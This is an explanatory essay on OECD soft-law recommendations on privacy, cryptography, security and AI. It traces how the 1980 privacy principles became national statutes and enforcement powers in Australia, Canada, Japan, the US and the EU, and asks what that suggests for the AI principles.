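# What became of the OECD's privacy, cryptography and security guidelines, and what that predicts for its AI principles

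## What an OECD recommendation is and how its effects can be measured

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich democracies. Its staff collect statistics and study economic policy, and its members use it to agree common standards on subjects from foreign bribery to tractor testing. Many of those standards concern information technology, including guidelines on privacy (1980), cryptography (1997) and the security of information systems (2002), and principles on artificial intelligence (2019). None of these four has ever been legally binding, but national laws that regulators enforce now contain counterparts to much of the privacy guidelines. It is an open question whether the AI principles will also be written into law.

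### Decisions, recommendations and agreements

Twenty governments signed the OECD's founding treaty in Paris on 14 December 1960. The *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) assigns all formal acts to a Council on which every member sits, represented by ministers or permanent representatives. Under Article 5, the organisation may take decisions, which bind all members unless the Council provides otherwise, make recommendations to members, and enter into agreements with members, other states and international organisations.

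Article 6 gives each member one vote and requires mutual agreement for both decisions and recommendations, so a single government can normally block either. A government that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, and the text then applies only to the other members. Even a decision binds a member only once that member has completed its own constitutional procedures. None of the treaty's 21 articles creates a court or provides for fines.

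The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that recommendations "represent a political commitment to the principles they contain" and that adherents are expected to do their best. An adherent is a country, OECD member or not, that has formally accepted a given recommendation. Nobody can take an adherent to court for failing to do its best, so recommendations are what lawyers call soft law, meaning written international or industry norms that no court or regulator can enforce as such. Other OECD instruments are binding. The OECD's *Standard-Setting Review* (2021) gives as examples the Codes of Liberalisation, which are decisions on cross-border capital movements and services, and the Anti-Bribery Convention, an international agreement that binds the states that are parties to it.

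The OECD mostly produces soft law. In its annual update on standard-setting, the OECD (2025) counted around 500 legal instruments since its creation, 270 of them in force and the vast majority not binding. It is still adding to them, and in June 2026 ministers welcomed a new recommendation on quantum technologies (OECD, 2026). To explain why governments carry out commitments that nobody can enforce, the OECD credits the evidence behind its standards, their adoption by consensus, and the toolkits and periodic reviews that follow. That may well be right, but it is the OECD's account of its own success. Countries that want to join face stronger pressure to comply because, as the OECD explains, its committees assess each candidate against every legal instrument in force. That pressure doesn't apply to existing members.

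### How the Council made the AI recommendation

The OECD held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 its committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group, which had over 50 members from government, industry, civil society, trade unions, the technical community and universities. OECD delegations and advisory committees nominated them, according to TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a notice from the trade unions' advisory committee at the OECD. The OECD's list of participants includes Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, Verity Harding of DeepMind, and researchers from MIT and Harvard. The people who helped to scope the principles therefore included employees of companies the principles would later apply to.

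The group met four times, first in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018. The World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group Meeting* announced that the last meeting, set for Dubai in February 2019, would complete the framework of principles. According to the OECD's summary, the experts' paper offered a common understanding of what an AI system is, set out a framework for the stages of its life, and scoped the principles. The committee, not the experts, then drafted the recommendation from this paper, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019.

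The AI principles took eight months from the first expert meeting to adoption. The privacy guidelines took much longer. The subject first came up at the OECD in 1969, and the organisation held a seminar in 1974 and a symposium in 1977, then convened an expert group under the Australian Michael Kirby, before adopting the guidelines in 1980.

All 36 OECD members at the time accepted the AI principles at once, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). By the 2024 revision, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had accepted them, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

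The Council has changed the text twice. On 8 November 2023 it rewrote only the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative systems, which produce content. In a broader revision on 3 May 2024, ministers added passages on disinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and moved risk management under the heading of accountability. The revised text also says that mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or exhibits undesired behaviour. Because the recommendation is soft law, no parliament had to ratify either revision.

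The drawback of that convenience is that the text is full of qualifiers such as "as appropriate", "where feasible and useful" and "consistent with the state of the art". A legislator who wanted to turn the provision on overriding AI systems into a legal duty would still have to decide who must build the mechanism, which systems need it, and how much harm is undue.

### The four texts compared

The details below come from four OECD documents: the *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980), in its 2013 version; the *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines for the Security of Information Systems* (2002); the AI recommendation; and the *Conclusion of the Fifth Review of the 1997 Recommendation* (2024), used for the dates and reviews of the cryptography guidelines.

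| Text and date | Principles | Addressees | Review clause | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, 23 September 1980 | Collection limitation; data quality; purpose specification; use limitation; security safeguards; openness; individual participation; accountability | Member countries; non-members may adhere. Many provisions concern the "data controller", whoever decides on the use of the data | Report to the Council within five years, then "as appropriate"; next report due in 2026 | In force; the Council revised it on 11 July 2013 and kept the eight principles |
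| Cryptography, 27 March 1997 | Trust in cryptographic methods; choice of methods; market-driven development; standards; protection of privacy and personal data; lawful access; liability; international co-operation | Member countries | Review at least every five years; next report, jointly with other security texts, due in 2027 | In force and unchanged |
| Security, 25 July 2002 | Awareness; responsibility; response; ethics; democracy; risk assessment; security design and implementation; security management; reassessment | All "participants": governments, businesses, other organisations and individual users | Review every five years | The Council abrogated it on 17 September 2015 |
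| AI, 22 May 2019 | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; accountability. Five recommendations on government policy follow | Adherents, and all "AI actors", meaning those who play an active part in a system's life, including those who deploy or operate it | Report within five years of the revision, so by May 2029, and at least every ten years after that | In force; the Council revised it in November 2023 and May 2024 |

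In the cryptography row, "lawful access" means the authorities' legal power to obtain the readable content of encrypted data, or the keys to it. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Digital Security Risk Management* (2015) replaced the security guidelines, and the Council abrogated it too in September 2022.

The texts place different demands on governments. Under the privacy guidelines, member countries should "adopt laws protecting privacy", set up authorities to enforce them, and provide adequate sanctions. The AI recommendation contains nothing as direct. Governments should "review and adapt, as appropriate" their policy and regulatory frameworks, which a government can do by reviewing its laws and leaving them unchanged. In the preamble to the security guidelines, the Council stated that the guidelines were voluntary and did not affect the sovereign rights of nations.

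### Four tests of effect

It is not very informative to ask whether a country "follows" an OECD text. A minister who quotes it in a speech follows it in some sense, and so does a regulator who fines a company for doing what it advises against. Four narrower questions separate these cases:

1. Is the text cited? Some government, standards body or company names it in a document of its own.
2. Is it a legal duty? A statute, regulation or other binding rule obliges somebody to do what the principle describes.
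3. Does someone have power to enforce it? A regulator, a prosecutor or a court can respond to a breach with an order, a fine or damages.
4. Has that power been used? Somebody has exercised it in an actual case.

Different tests of a recommendation's effect can give very different answers. Suppose the Council recommended that anyone who runs a camera in a public place should put up a sign naming the operator. An adhering government endorses the text, quotes the sentence in full in a published national camera strategy, and sends the strategy to the OECD. The principle passes the citation test, but a shopkeeper with an unmarked camera has still broken no rule, and a passer-by who objects has nobody to complain to.

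Two years later the parliament passes an act requiring camera operators to put up a sign, so the shopkeeper is now in breach of a legal duty. But the act names no inspector, sets no fine and gives passers-by no right to sue, so the breach has no legal consequences. An amendment then allows the data protection office to fine operators up to €5,000. The principle has now hardened, meaning that a non-binding principle has become a legal duty with a penalty for breach. The shopkeeper's risk of being fined still depends on whether the office uses its power. If the office has two employees and has never opened a camera case, the principle passes on citation, duty and power but fails on use.

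An enforcement gap is a principle that governments have accepted but that no authority can enforce, or that an authority could enforce but does not. The invented country had the first kind of gap before the amendment and has the second kind after it. A lack of cases points to the second kind only where there is reason to think that breaches occur, since an office may never have fined anybody because every camera has its sign. Each principle also needs to be tested separately, because the same act could require the sign and leave out a companion principle on deleting the footage.

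Countries also don't necessarily pass the tests in order. A neighbouring state might have fined the owners of unmarked cameras for years, under a law older than the OECD text, without ever mentioning the OECD. It would fail the citation test and pass all the others, because it would be doing exactly what the Council recommended, though not because of the Council.

### Why resemblance does not show influence

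The camera laws of those two countries might match almost word for word, but no one could tell from the match where either law came from. An OECD text caused a law if, without the text, the law would not exist or would have come later or in a different form, and the wording alone can't establish that.

The way the OECD works makes it especially hard to tell whether a guideline caused the laws that resemble it. Recommendations need mutual agreement, so they tend to contain what member governments already do or are about to do. The OECD describes the 1980 privacy guidelines as a consensus of its countries on the handling of personal data. If a government gets the substance of its own bill written into a guideline and then passes the bill, the law will match the guideline even though the guideline changed nothing. Laws can also resemble a guideline because legislators in different countries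 face the same new technology at roughly the same time and may listen to the same experts.

A recommendation's effects are also harder to measure when its principles are broad. In its report to ministers on the AI recommendation, the OECD (2024) compared national AI strategies with the principles and found "significant commonalities", above all on inclusive growth, human-centred values, investment in research and the building of skills. Such overlap is to be expected, because a government with an AI strategy will fund research and training whether or not the OECD recommends them. The OECD also notes that only a few countries had such strategies in 2017, while 41 of the 46 adherents had one by January 2024. That is a large change, but AI itself changed a great deal over those years, and the early strategies came two years before the OECD recommendation.

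A comparison with countries outside the recommendation would help, and the same report has enough data for a crude one. The OECD's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The 46 adherents and the European Union accounted for 850 of them, about 18 each, and the other 23 jurisdictions for 170, about seven each. The recommendation could have caused this difference, but the difference could also have arisen without it, because the adherents are on the whole richer countries with more officials to write AI policies. Government contact points also supply the entries themselves, so the counts may partly reflect how fully each government reports.

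Explicit borrowing is better evidence. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their AI strategies draw on the principles, and the report lists the EU's AI Act among the texts that adopted the OECD's revised definition of an AI system. A shared definition is useful evidence of borrowing because there are many ways to define an AI system, and two drafters are unlikely to choose the same one by chance. But it doesn't show who borrowed from whom. When the Council revised the definition in 2023, it replaced the word "real" with "physical", and the OECD gives "alignment with other international processes" as one reason, so at least on this point the OECD was partly following others. Nor does a copied definition show that the duties around it came from the same source.

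A count of citations can overstate the OECD's influence when the reference is a courtesy, but it can also understate it, because a law can draw, through an intermediary, on an OECD text that its drafters never mention. The G20, the group of large economies, took its AI principles of June 2019 from the OECD's, and the UN General Assembly based a resolution on the 2002 security guidelines. If a country cites only one of those, the count misses the link to the OECD text, even though the OECD wrote the original. The most convincing cases combine a drafting record that shows officials working from the OECD text, wording too particular to be a coincidence, no earlier bill with the same content, and similar countries that lacked the text and did something else.

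## How the 1980 privacy principles were written into national statutes

When the Council adopted the privacy guidelines in September 1980, nine of the OECD's 24 members already had national privacy laws, which the guidelines can't have caused. Later statutes are better evidence of the guidelines' influence. The clearest cases are in Australia, New Zealand and Canada, where the drafters named the OECD text or worked from it. The United States government instead asked companies to endorse the guidelines voluntarily.

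### Privacy laws before 1980

Governments began moving their records onto mainframe computers in the 1960s, and by the early 1970s official committees in Britain, Canada, Sweden and the United States were studying the consequences for privacy. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection act in 1970. Sweden passed the first national one in 1973 and created a board to supervise it. By the end of the decade the United States, Canada, France, West Germany, Norway, Denmark, Austria and Luxembourg had passed laws too, according to the OECD's 2011 history of the guidelines, *The Evolving Privacy Landscape*.

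The American committee, which worked for the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, reported in 1973. It introduced the phrase "fair information practice" and proposed five rules. Nobody should keep a secret system of personal records. People should be able to find out what their records contain and how the keeper uses them, to stop the keeper from using the information for another purpose without their consent, and to correct mistakes. Organisations that hold such records should make sure the data are reliable and take precautions against misuse. Congress applied similar rules to federal agencies in the Privacy Act of 1974, but not to companies.

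The OECD's eight principles therefore contained little new. The American rules already covered data quality, reuse, security, openness, and access and correction. In Britain, a committee under Kenneth Younger had proposed in 1972 that organisations should collect only the minimum they needed. In its explanatory memorandum to the guidelines, the OECD described limits on collection, openly specified purposes and an identifiable responsible party as common features of the national approaches. *Fair Information Practices* (Gellman, 2025) dates the international convergence on these ideas to the late 1970s. The OECD added a short statement of the shared ideas that governments in North America, Europe and the Pacific had all accepted.

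In its preface to the guidelines, the OECD (1980) wrote that members could build the principles into their existing laws or, if they had none, base new laws on them. Fifteen members had no national law yet. Twelve of these were European and could draw equally well on Convention 108, a binding Council of Europe treaty that opened for signature in January 1981 and contained much the same principles, so it is hard to tell which text shaped a European statute of the 1980s. The other three, Australia, Japan and New Zealand, had no regional treaty to copy, so their laws are a better place to look for the OECD's influence.

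### Two aims and eight principles

The guidelines had two aims, to protect privacy and to keep personal data moving between countries. The OECD, an economic organisation, took up the subject because of the second. If every country passed its own data law, a company might be unable to send its payroll or customer files from one office to another. Some governments also suspected that the laws, or the objections to them, served commercial interests. At the OECD's symposium in 1977, Louis Joinet, who headed the French data protection authority and later helped to draft the guidelines, said that "information is power, and economic information is economic power." Michael Kirby, who chaired the expert group, thought it "something of a miracle" that its members agreed on a text.

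Their compromise was that each country would protect personal data to at least the standard of the eight principles, and in return the others would not restrict the flow of data to it. For example, if an Australian insurer sent policy files to Japan for processing, the Australian government should not interfere unless Japan did "not yet substantially observe" the guidelines, or someone was re-exporting the data to get round Australian law. A country could also hold back sensitive categories of data that the other country did not protect equivalently.

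The principles are easiest to understand from a case in which somebody ignored them. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Industry Does a Poor Job of Protecting Privacy, Study Says* recounts one that David Linowes, a University of Illinois professor, described in 1989. A woman in Chicago hired a lawyer to find out why she kept failing to get government jobs. A prospective employer had obtained her primary school records from a database, found a note by an angry teacher that read "Mother is crazy", and reasoned that the daughter might be too.

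Under the collection limitation principle, the school should have limited what it recorded and obtained the information lawfully and fairly. Under the data quality principle, data should be relevant to their purpose and, as far as that purpose requires, accurate, complete and up to date. A record of an old outburst about somebody's mother does not meet that standard. The purpose specification principle required the school to decide what the records were for by the time it collected the information. The use limitation principle would have barred it from releasing the records for hiring decisions without the woman's consent or legal authority. The security safeguards principle requires reasonable precautions against loss and unauthorised access.

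The other three principles concern what she could do about it. Openness would have let her easily learn that the database existed, what it was for and who ran it. Individual participation would have entitled her to see her record within a reasonable time and in an understandable form, but she needed a lawyer just to discover that the note existed. It would also have let her challenge the record and have it corrected or erased if the challenge succeeded. Accountability makes one identifiable party, the data controller, responsible for following the principles.

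The 1980 guidelines were weaker on enforcement than the current version. Members were to "endeavour to" adopt appropriate legislation, encourage self-regulation, and provide adequate sanctions and remedies. The guidelines did not call for specialised enforcement authorities until the 2013 revision. Governments had disagreed in the 1970s over whether to have licensing and inspection boards, and the expert group left each country to decide how to enforce the principles. A government could therefore accept the guidelines in good faith and set up a regulator with wide powers, appoint an ombudsman, or write to industry.

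### Australia and New Zealand

Australia's Privacy Act 1988 cites the OECD guidelines in its preamble, which states that the OECD Council has recommended them and that Australia has told the organisation it will take part. The act sets out 11 Information Privacy Principles, which the OECD says are based directly on the guidelines.

Even in Australia, the guidelines were only one of several causes. The Australian Law Reform Commission began an inquiry into privacy in 1976, four years before the guidelines, and published its report in 1983. Kirby chaired the commission for most of that time, so Australia was partly adopting a text that its own law reformer had helped to write. Domestic politics also helps explain the timing of the act. The government proposed a privacy bill in 1986 to accompany a national identity card, then abandoned the card in 1987 after a public campaign against it. It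 passed the privacy law in 1988, together with wider use of tax file numbers. Without the OECD, Australia would probably still have passed some privacy law in the late 1980s, though perhaps with different principles.

Australia's 1988 principles bound federal agencies but not ordinary companies. Parliament extended the act to the private sector from December 2001, with a second set of ten principles that added rules on anonymity, identifiers and transfers abroad. In 2014 a single set of 13 principles replaced both sets. Most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less remained exempt.

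New Zealand's Privacy Act 1993 covered government and business from the start. Its long title describes it as an act to protect privacy "in general accordance with" the OECD recommendation. The first four of its 12 principles elaborate the OECD's rules on collection and purpose. Another principle, which has no OECD counterpart, restricts the use of unique identifiers, such as a number that several organisations could use to link their files on the same person.

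New Zealand's Privacy Act 1993 referred to the OECD guidelines in its title, and a 2010 amendment made the OECD's basic principles part of a legal test. The amendment allowed the privacy commissioner to prohibit certain transfers of data from New Zealand to a third country if, among other conditions, the transfer would probably lead to a breach of those principles, which Parliament printed in a schedule to the act. The Privacy Act 2020, which replaced the 1993 act, still names the guidelines in its statement of purpose.

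### Canada's route through an industry code

Canada had fair information rules for its federal government from 1977, but no comparable federal rules for business. In the 1990s a Canadian Standards Association committee, with members from companies, government, trade unions and civil society, set out to write a voluntary code. The committee started from the OECD guidelines, moved accountability to the front, made consent a separate principle and added a right to challenge an organisation's compliance. The resulting Model Code of 1996 has ten principles.

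Parliament then took the unusual step of attaching the code to the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act of 2000 as Schedule 1 and ordering organisations to comply with it, rather than translating it into statutory language. Because the voluntary code mixed firm rules with advice, the act specifies that "should" in the schedule marks a recommendation and imposes no obligation, so only the sentences with "shall" became law.

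Of the national cases, Canada's provides the best evidence that the OECD guidelines shaped a statute's text, because the committee began with the guidelines and the act reproduces the committee's work. It is much weaker evidence that the guidelines caused Canada to legislate. Parliament passed the act in 2000, twenty years after the guidelines. Quebec had already passed its own private-sector privacy law in 1993, and in 1995 the European Union had adopted a directive that restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection.

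The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also considered basing an international standard on the code. Its consumer committee voted unanimously for such a standard in May 1996, according to an OECD inventory of privacy instruments. In June 1998 an advisory group concluded that it was too early to decide whether the standard was desirable or practical. ISO was still considering whether to adopt the code when a national parliament made it law.

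### Japan and the Asia-Pacific framework

Japan passed the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, its general law for business, in 2003, and the act took full effect in April 2005. It incorporates the OECD principles but at first applied only to businesses that handled data on more than 5,000 people. Ministries enforced it separately, each in its own industries, and had issued 40 sets of guidelines for 27 sectors by the time of the OECD's 2011 history. Japan created an independent commission in 2016 and dropped the 5,000-person threshold in 2017. South Korea, which joined the OECD in 1996, started with an even narrower law. Its 2001 act covered only providers of information and communications networks until the government extended it to 14 other types of business in 2009.

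Australia legislated eight years after the guidelines, New Zealand after 13, Canada after 20 for its private sector, and Japan after 23. The later a country legislated, the more other influences could have shaped its law, including the internet and the European directive. The OECD credits the guidelines with particular influence on countries that had no law in 1980, and the Australian and New Zealand texts support this. But the OECD was assessing its own work, with help from a staff member at Canada's privacy commission, and it also acknowledges that the European directive was highly influential outside Europe.

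The guidelines also spread to countries outside the OECD through Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, only seven of which were OECD members in 2011. In November 2004, APEC ministers endorsed a Privacy Framework with nine principles. It refers to the OECD guidelines and, like them, is non-binding. The American Law Institute (2024), a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model legal rules, writes that the framework's principles "strongly reflect" the OECD's.

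In 2003, while the APEC framework was still in draft, the Australian law professor Graham Greenleaf called it "OECD Lite". He objected that APEC was treating the OECD's 1980 text as a ceiling, although many countries had since adopted stricter laws, and was weakening even that text. The final framework partly supports his criticism. It has no separate principles on purpose specification or openness, although its rule on notice covers part of both. It also lets organisations use data for purposes "compatible or related" to the original one, whereas the OECD text allows purposes that are not incompatible and expects the data controller to specify each change.

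APEC did loosen the OECD principle, but less than the label suggests, because the principle was already fairly permissive. APEC also added a principle on preventing harm, under which safeguards and remedies should be proportionate to the likely damage. A forum that included countries with no privacy law may have been able to agree only on a weaker text.

### Use limitation in three texts

Suppose a business collects home addresses to deliver parcels and later wants to sell the list to an insurer to use in setting premiums. Under paragraph 10 of the OECD guidelines, the business should not disclose the addresses for a purpose other than the specified one without the customers' consent or the authority of law. It might argue that setting premiums is not incompatible with delivering parcels. The argument is weak, but under the guidelines alone nobody is responsible for rejecting it.

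The table sets the OECD principle beside the Australian clause of 1988 and the Canadian one of 2000.

| Text | When the holder may use data for a new purpose | Who could enforce it at first | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD guidelines, paragraph 10 | With consent or by authority of law; paragraph 9 also allows compatible purposes, if specified | Nobody | The principle is unchanged and still not binding |
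| Australia, Information Privacy Principle 10 | With consent; where law requires or authorises it; for a directly related purpose; to avert a serious and imminent threat to life or health; for law enforcement or public revenue | The privacy commissioner, on complaints against federal agencies | Principle 6 of the present set also binds larger businesses; the Federal Court has been able to impose civil penalties since 2014 |
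| Canada, Schedule 1, clause 4.5 | With consent or as required by law; section 7 of the act lists further exceptions, such as emergencies | The privacy commissioner, who investigates and recommends; the Federal Court, which can order changes and award damages | The commissioner gained the power to make compliance agreements in 2015 |

The Australian clause spells out exceptions that the OECD left to "the authority of law". The Canadian clause is closer to the OECD's wording, but Parliament put its exceptions elsewhere in the act, so the act as a whole is a little less similar than the clause. None of those exceptions covers selling addresses to an insurer, so the business would need consent. But the code lets organisations rely on implied consent for less sensitive information, so there could be disputes about what a customer has agreed to.

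In Australia in 1990, the same sale would not have broken the act, because the business was not a federal agency. Today, if the business is large enough, Principle 6 forbids the sale unless the customers consent, the law allows it, or the new purpose is related to the old one and customers would reasonably expect it. The commissioner can investigate and order compensation. Since Parliament raised the maximum penalty in December 2022, the Federal Court can impose a penalty of A$50 million or more on a company for serious breaches.

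Courts in both countries took a long time to use these powers. In 2010 a Canadian judge awarded the first damages under the 2000 act, C$5,000 against the credit bureau TransUnion for inaccurate information about a man who had applied for a loan. Australia's Federal Court imposed the first civil penalties under the Privacy Act in October 2025, 37 years after the act was passed, when it ordered Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million over a data breach. The two cases concerned the counterparts of the data quality and security principles, not use limitation.

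Canada's commissioner still had no power to issue binding orders or fines under the act in January 2025, when a government bill to add both lapsed at the end of the parliamentary session. The two statutes therefore differ greatly in enforcement powers, although both are based on the same guidelines. The OECD's 2011 history notes that many early privacy laws gave their supervisors limited powers, as the guidelines allowed.

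### American companies endorse the guidelines

American ideas shaped the debate that led to the guidelines. *Privacy and Data Protection in an International Perspective* (Bygrave, 2010) observes that the American discussion of computers and privacy in the 1960s and early 1970s had considerable influence elsewhere. Yet the United States did not follow Australia in turning the OECD principles into a general statute, and relied instead on self-regulation, the guidelines' other suggestion.

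After 1980 the US Department of Commerce sent letters to 750 corporations, urging them to adopt the guidelines. The government showed less interest in legislation. *Privacy Policy Activities of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (1984), a review by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the department's privacy policy agency had played a substantial part in developing voluntary international guidelines but had devoted little staff time to privacy legislation since 1981.

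Harry DeMaio, IBM's director of data security programs, told a meeting of IBM customers in 1983 that the private sector had "responded favorably" to the request for endorsements. In *International Information Environment*, DeMaio preferred the guidelines to Convention 108 because they gave more weight to voluntary compliance, and he saw no need for fundamental change in American privacy policy. He was not a neutral witness, since he represented IBM before governments on these questions and sat on a State Department advisory committee, but his account helps explain why companies were willing to sign. An endorsement showed foreign governments that American business took privacy seriously, without creating any new legal duty at home.

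Endorsing the guidelines did not require a company to change how it handled data, and evidence from the end of the decade suggests that much of American business had not changed. In 1989 Linowes surveyed 126 of the Fortune 500 and judged that industry protected privacy poorly. His recommendations included an "enforceable expectation of privacy", with some recourse for people whose privacy a company had violated. The survey shows that large companies in general were some way short of the standard the government had urged on them, but it can't show how many endorsers kept their word, because Linowes did not single them out.

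*In Support of a Data Protection Board in the United States* (Rotenberg, 1991) gives examples of what companies could lawfully do. The tobacco company Philip Morris offered free copies of the Bill of Rights and asked callers for their home telephone numbers, though it did not need them to mail the copies. Citicorp was collecting records from supermarkets of what individual customers bought. The software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax planned to sell a compact disc with the names, incomes and buying habits of 120 million people. Few of those people had agreed to this use of their information, and no law prevented Equifax from selling it. The two companies cancelled the disc in January 1991 after a public outcry, but such protest depended on people hearing about the product before it went on sale.

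### Why the United States has no general privacy statute

Rotenberg recalls that a privacy protection commission was central to the stronger system Congress developed in the early 1970s, but Congress never enacted that part. Instead, it legislated one industry at a time. *Is There Any Way Forward for Privacy Legislation in the United States?* (Gellman, 2025) traces this approach back to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a response to unfairness in credit reporting. Few people thought of the act as a privacy law at the time. Later statutes covered medical records, bank customers and children's use of websites. In 1988, the year of Australia's general act, Congress passed a law protecting the privacy of video rentals after a newspaper published a Supreme Court nominee's rental history.

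These laws can be strict, and regulators enforce them. But a company's duties depend on its industry, so a hospital and a fitness app may hold similar facts about the same person under different rules. Reidenberg (1994), in *Setting Standards for Fair Information Practice in the U.S. Private Sector*, attributes this industry-by-industry approach to a political tradition that distrusts government restrictions on the flow of information. American constitutional rights mostly protect citizens against the state, not against one another. Reidenberg also thought that industry had used self-regulation to avoid legislation for almost 20 years, and that self-regulation and the consensus behind it had broken down by the early 1990s.

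There is a principled case for treating companies differently from governments. The Cato Institute (2010), a libertarian think tank, argued on the guidelines' 30th anniversary that governments have strong incentives to misuse information, while private firms face punishment from both the market and the courts. On this view, applying the same principles to both raises prices without improving privacy much. The argument is weakest where customers can't see what a company does. Shoppers who don't know that their supermarket passes on a list of their purchases are unlikely to switch to another because of it, and they may not be able to prove any loss in court.

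Outside the sector laws, the main federal constraint on companies is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Protection Law*, the FTC fills some of the gaps between statutes with its general power to prohibit unfair and deceptive practices. A company that sells its customers' data after promising not to has deceived them. The FTC brought its first internet privacy case on this basis in 1998, when it accused GeoCities, a host of personal web pages, of misrepresenting how it used the information people gave when they registered.

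The law can therefore hold a company to a voluntary promise, but it doesn't require the company to follow the OECD principles. This gives companies a reason to avoid making promises, because a company that promises nothing is harder to accuse of deception. *Privacy Online* (Federal Trade Commission, 1998) surveyed some 1,400 websites and found that more than 85% collected personal information, while only 14% of those in its general commercial sample gave any notice of what they did with it. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it, as it did with Facebook, which paid $5 billion in 2019 over a 2012 order.

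The deception rule covers even claims about the APEC framework. APEC built a certification scheme on its principles, and in 2016 the FTC settled a case against Very Incognito Technologies, a vaporiser maker that had falsely claimed to be certified. The offence was the false claim, so the FTC would have had no such case if the company had ignored the APEC principles and never mentioned them.

From 1997, industry tried again to regulate itself, as Congress and the FTC began to take an interest in the internet. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) reviewed the leading schemes of the following decade and, as its title indicates, found that many had failed. The FTC lost patience with voluntary measures in 2000 and asked Congress for an online privacy law, but Congress did not pass one.

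States have gone further. California passed a general consumer privacy act in 2018, and in 2020 its voters strengthened the act and created an agency to enforce it. By 2025 about 20 states had such laws. Egri-Thomas (2025), in *Who's Protecting Your Personal Data?*, considers these laws heavily influenced by the technology industry and inattentive to the actual harms that consumers suffer. California has nevertheless enforced a form of use limitation, the principle compared above, 45 years after the OECD adopted its version. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after the state's attorney general accused it of, among other things, sharing article titles that hinted at readers' diagnoses with advertisers, a use that readers would not have expected. The OECD deserves little direct credit for this, since California's legislators had a much more recent model in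 European law.

Congress came closest to passing a general privacy statute in July 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. A successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in June 2024 when the same committee cancelled the session scheduled to consider it. Both bills ran into disputes over whether federal law should override stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. Egri-Thomas noted in February 2025 that the United States had neither a general federal privacy law nor a data protection agency, and that July Gellman was still asking whether there was any way forward.

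## How European law gave privacy rules regulators and penalties

Since 1995 the European Union has had general privacy legislation covering business and government, with an independent authority in every member country to enforce it. The US Congress has never passed such a law. The European principles overlap heavily with the OECD's, but European institutions added compulsory regulators, limits on sending data abroad and, much later, very large fines.

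### Convention 108, the 1995 directive and the GDPR

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drafted Convention 108 while the OECD was drafting its guidelines. *The Transatlantic Relationship and the future Global Governance* describes a well-documented exchange of views between the experts on the two projects, and Kirby later suggested that his OECD group was able to draw on the Council's work. The two texts' matching principles are therefore poor evidence that the OECD guidelines influenced the treaty.

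The convention came into force in October 1985. It obliges every state that ratifies it to write the principles into national law. It also requires extra protection for sensitive data, such as records of health, religion and political opinion, whereas the OECD guidelines only allow countries to treat such data differently. The convention did not originally require states to create a regulator. The Council of Europe added that requirement in a 2001 protocol, which Greenleaf (2016), in *Renewing data protection Convention 108*, describes as a response to the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive.

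An EU directive requires each member state to pass a law that achieves a stated result. Sweden, France and several other countries already had privacy regulators by 1980, and the 1995 directive made them compulsory. Each state needed at least one authority that acted "with complete independence", could demand information and order a company to erase data or stop using it, and would hear complaints from anybody. Under such a law, the woman in Chicago whose school file called her mother crazy could have taken her case to the authority instead of hiring a lawyer.

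Member states had to comply with this. In March 2010 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that Germany had broken the directive because its regional governments supervised the data protection authorities responsible for private companies. The OECD could have done no more than criticise Germany in a report.

The directive also required more of companies than the 1980 principles did. They needed a legal ground for any use of personal data, such as consent or a contract with the person. They could not normally base an important decision about someone solely on an automated profile, a rule that Bygrave notes is rare outside Europe. But the directive let each state set its own penalties, and some set them very low. When the French authority, the CNIL, fined Google in January 2014 for breaking privacy rules, it could impose only €150,000.

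The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive on 25 May 2018. As a regulation, it binds organisations without the need for national statutes, and it covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. In January 2019 the CNIL fined Google again, this time €50 million.

| Text | Whom it binds | Independent regulator | Penalties | Sending data abroad |
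|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD guidelines, 1980 | Nobody | Not required; the 2013 revision recommends enforcement authorities | "Adequate sanctions", which each country chooses | Members should not restrict flows to countries that substantially observe the guidelines |
| Convention 108, 1981 | States that ratify it | Required only by the 2001 protocol | Each state chooses | No bans between parties on privacy grounds alone, with exceptions |
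| EU directive, 1995 | EU member states | Required | Each state chooses | Free within the EU; elsewhere, only with adequate protection or under an exception |
| GDPR, in force since 2018 | Organisations directly | Required, with power to fine | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | As in the directive, with more detailed tests |

The GDPR's rule on new uses of data is close to the OECD's. Article 5 bars an organisation from processing data in a way that is "incompatible" with the purposes for which it collected them. If the parcel business sold its customers' addresses to an insurer, it would break both rules, but only the GDPR would expose it to a fine, which would fall in the highest band.

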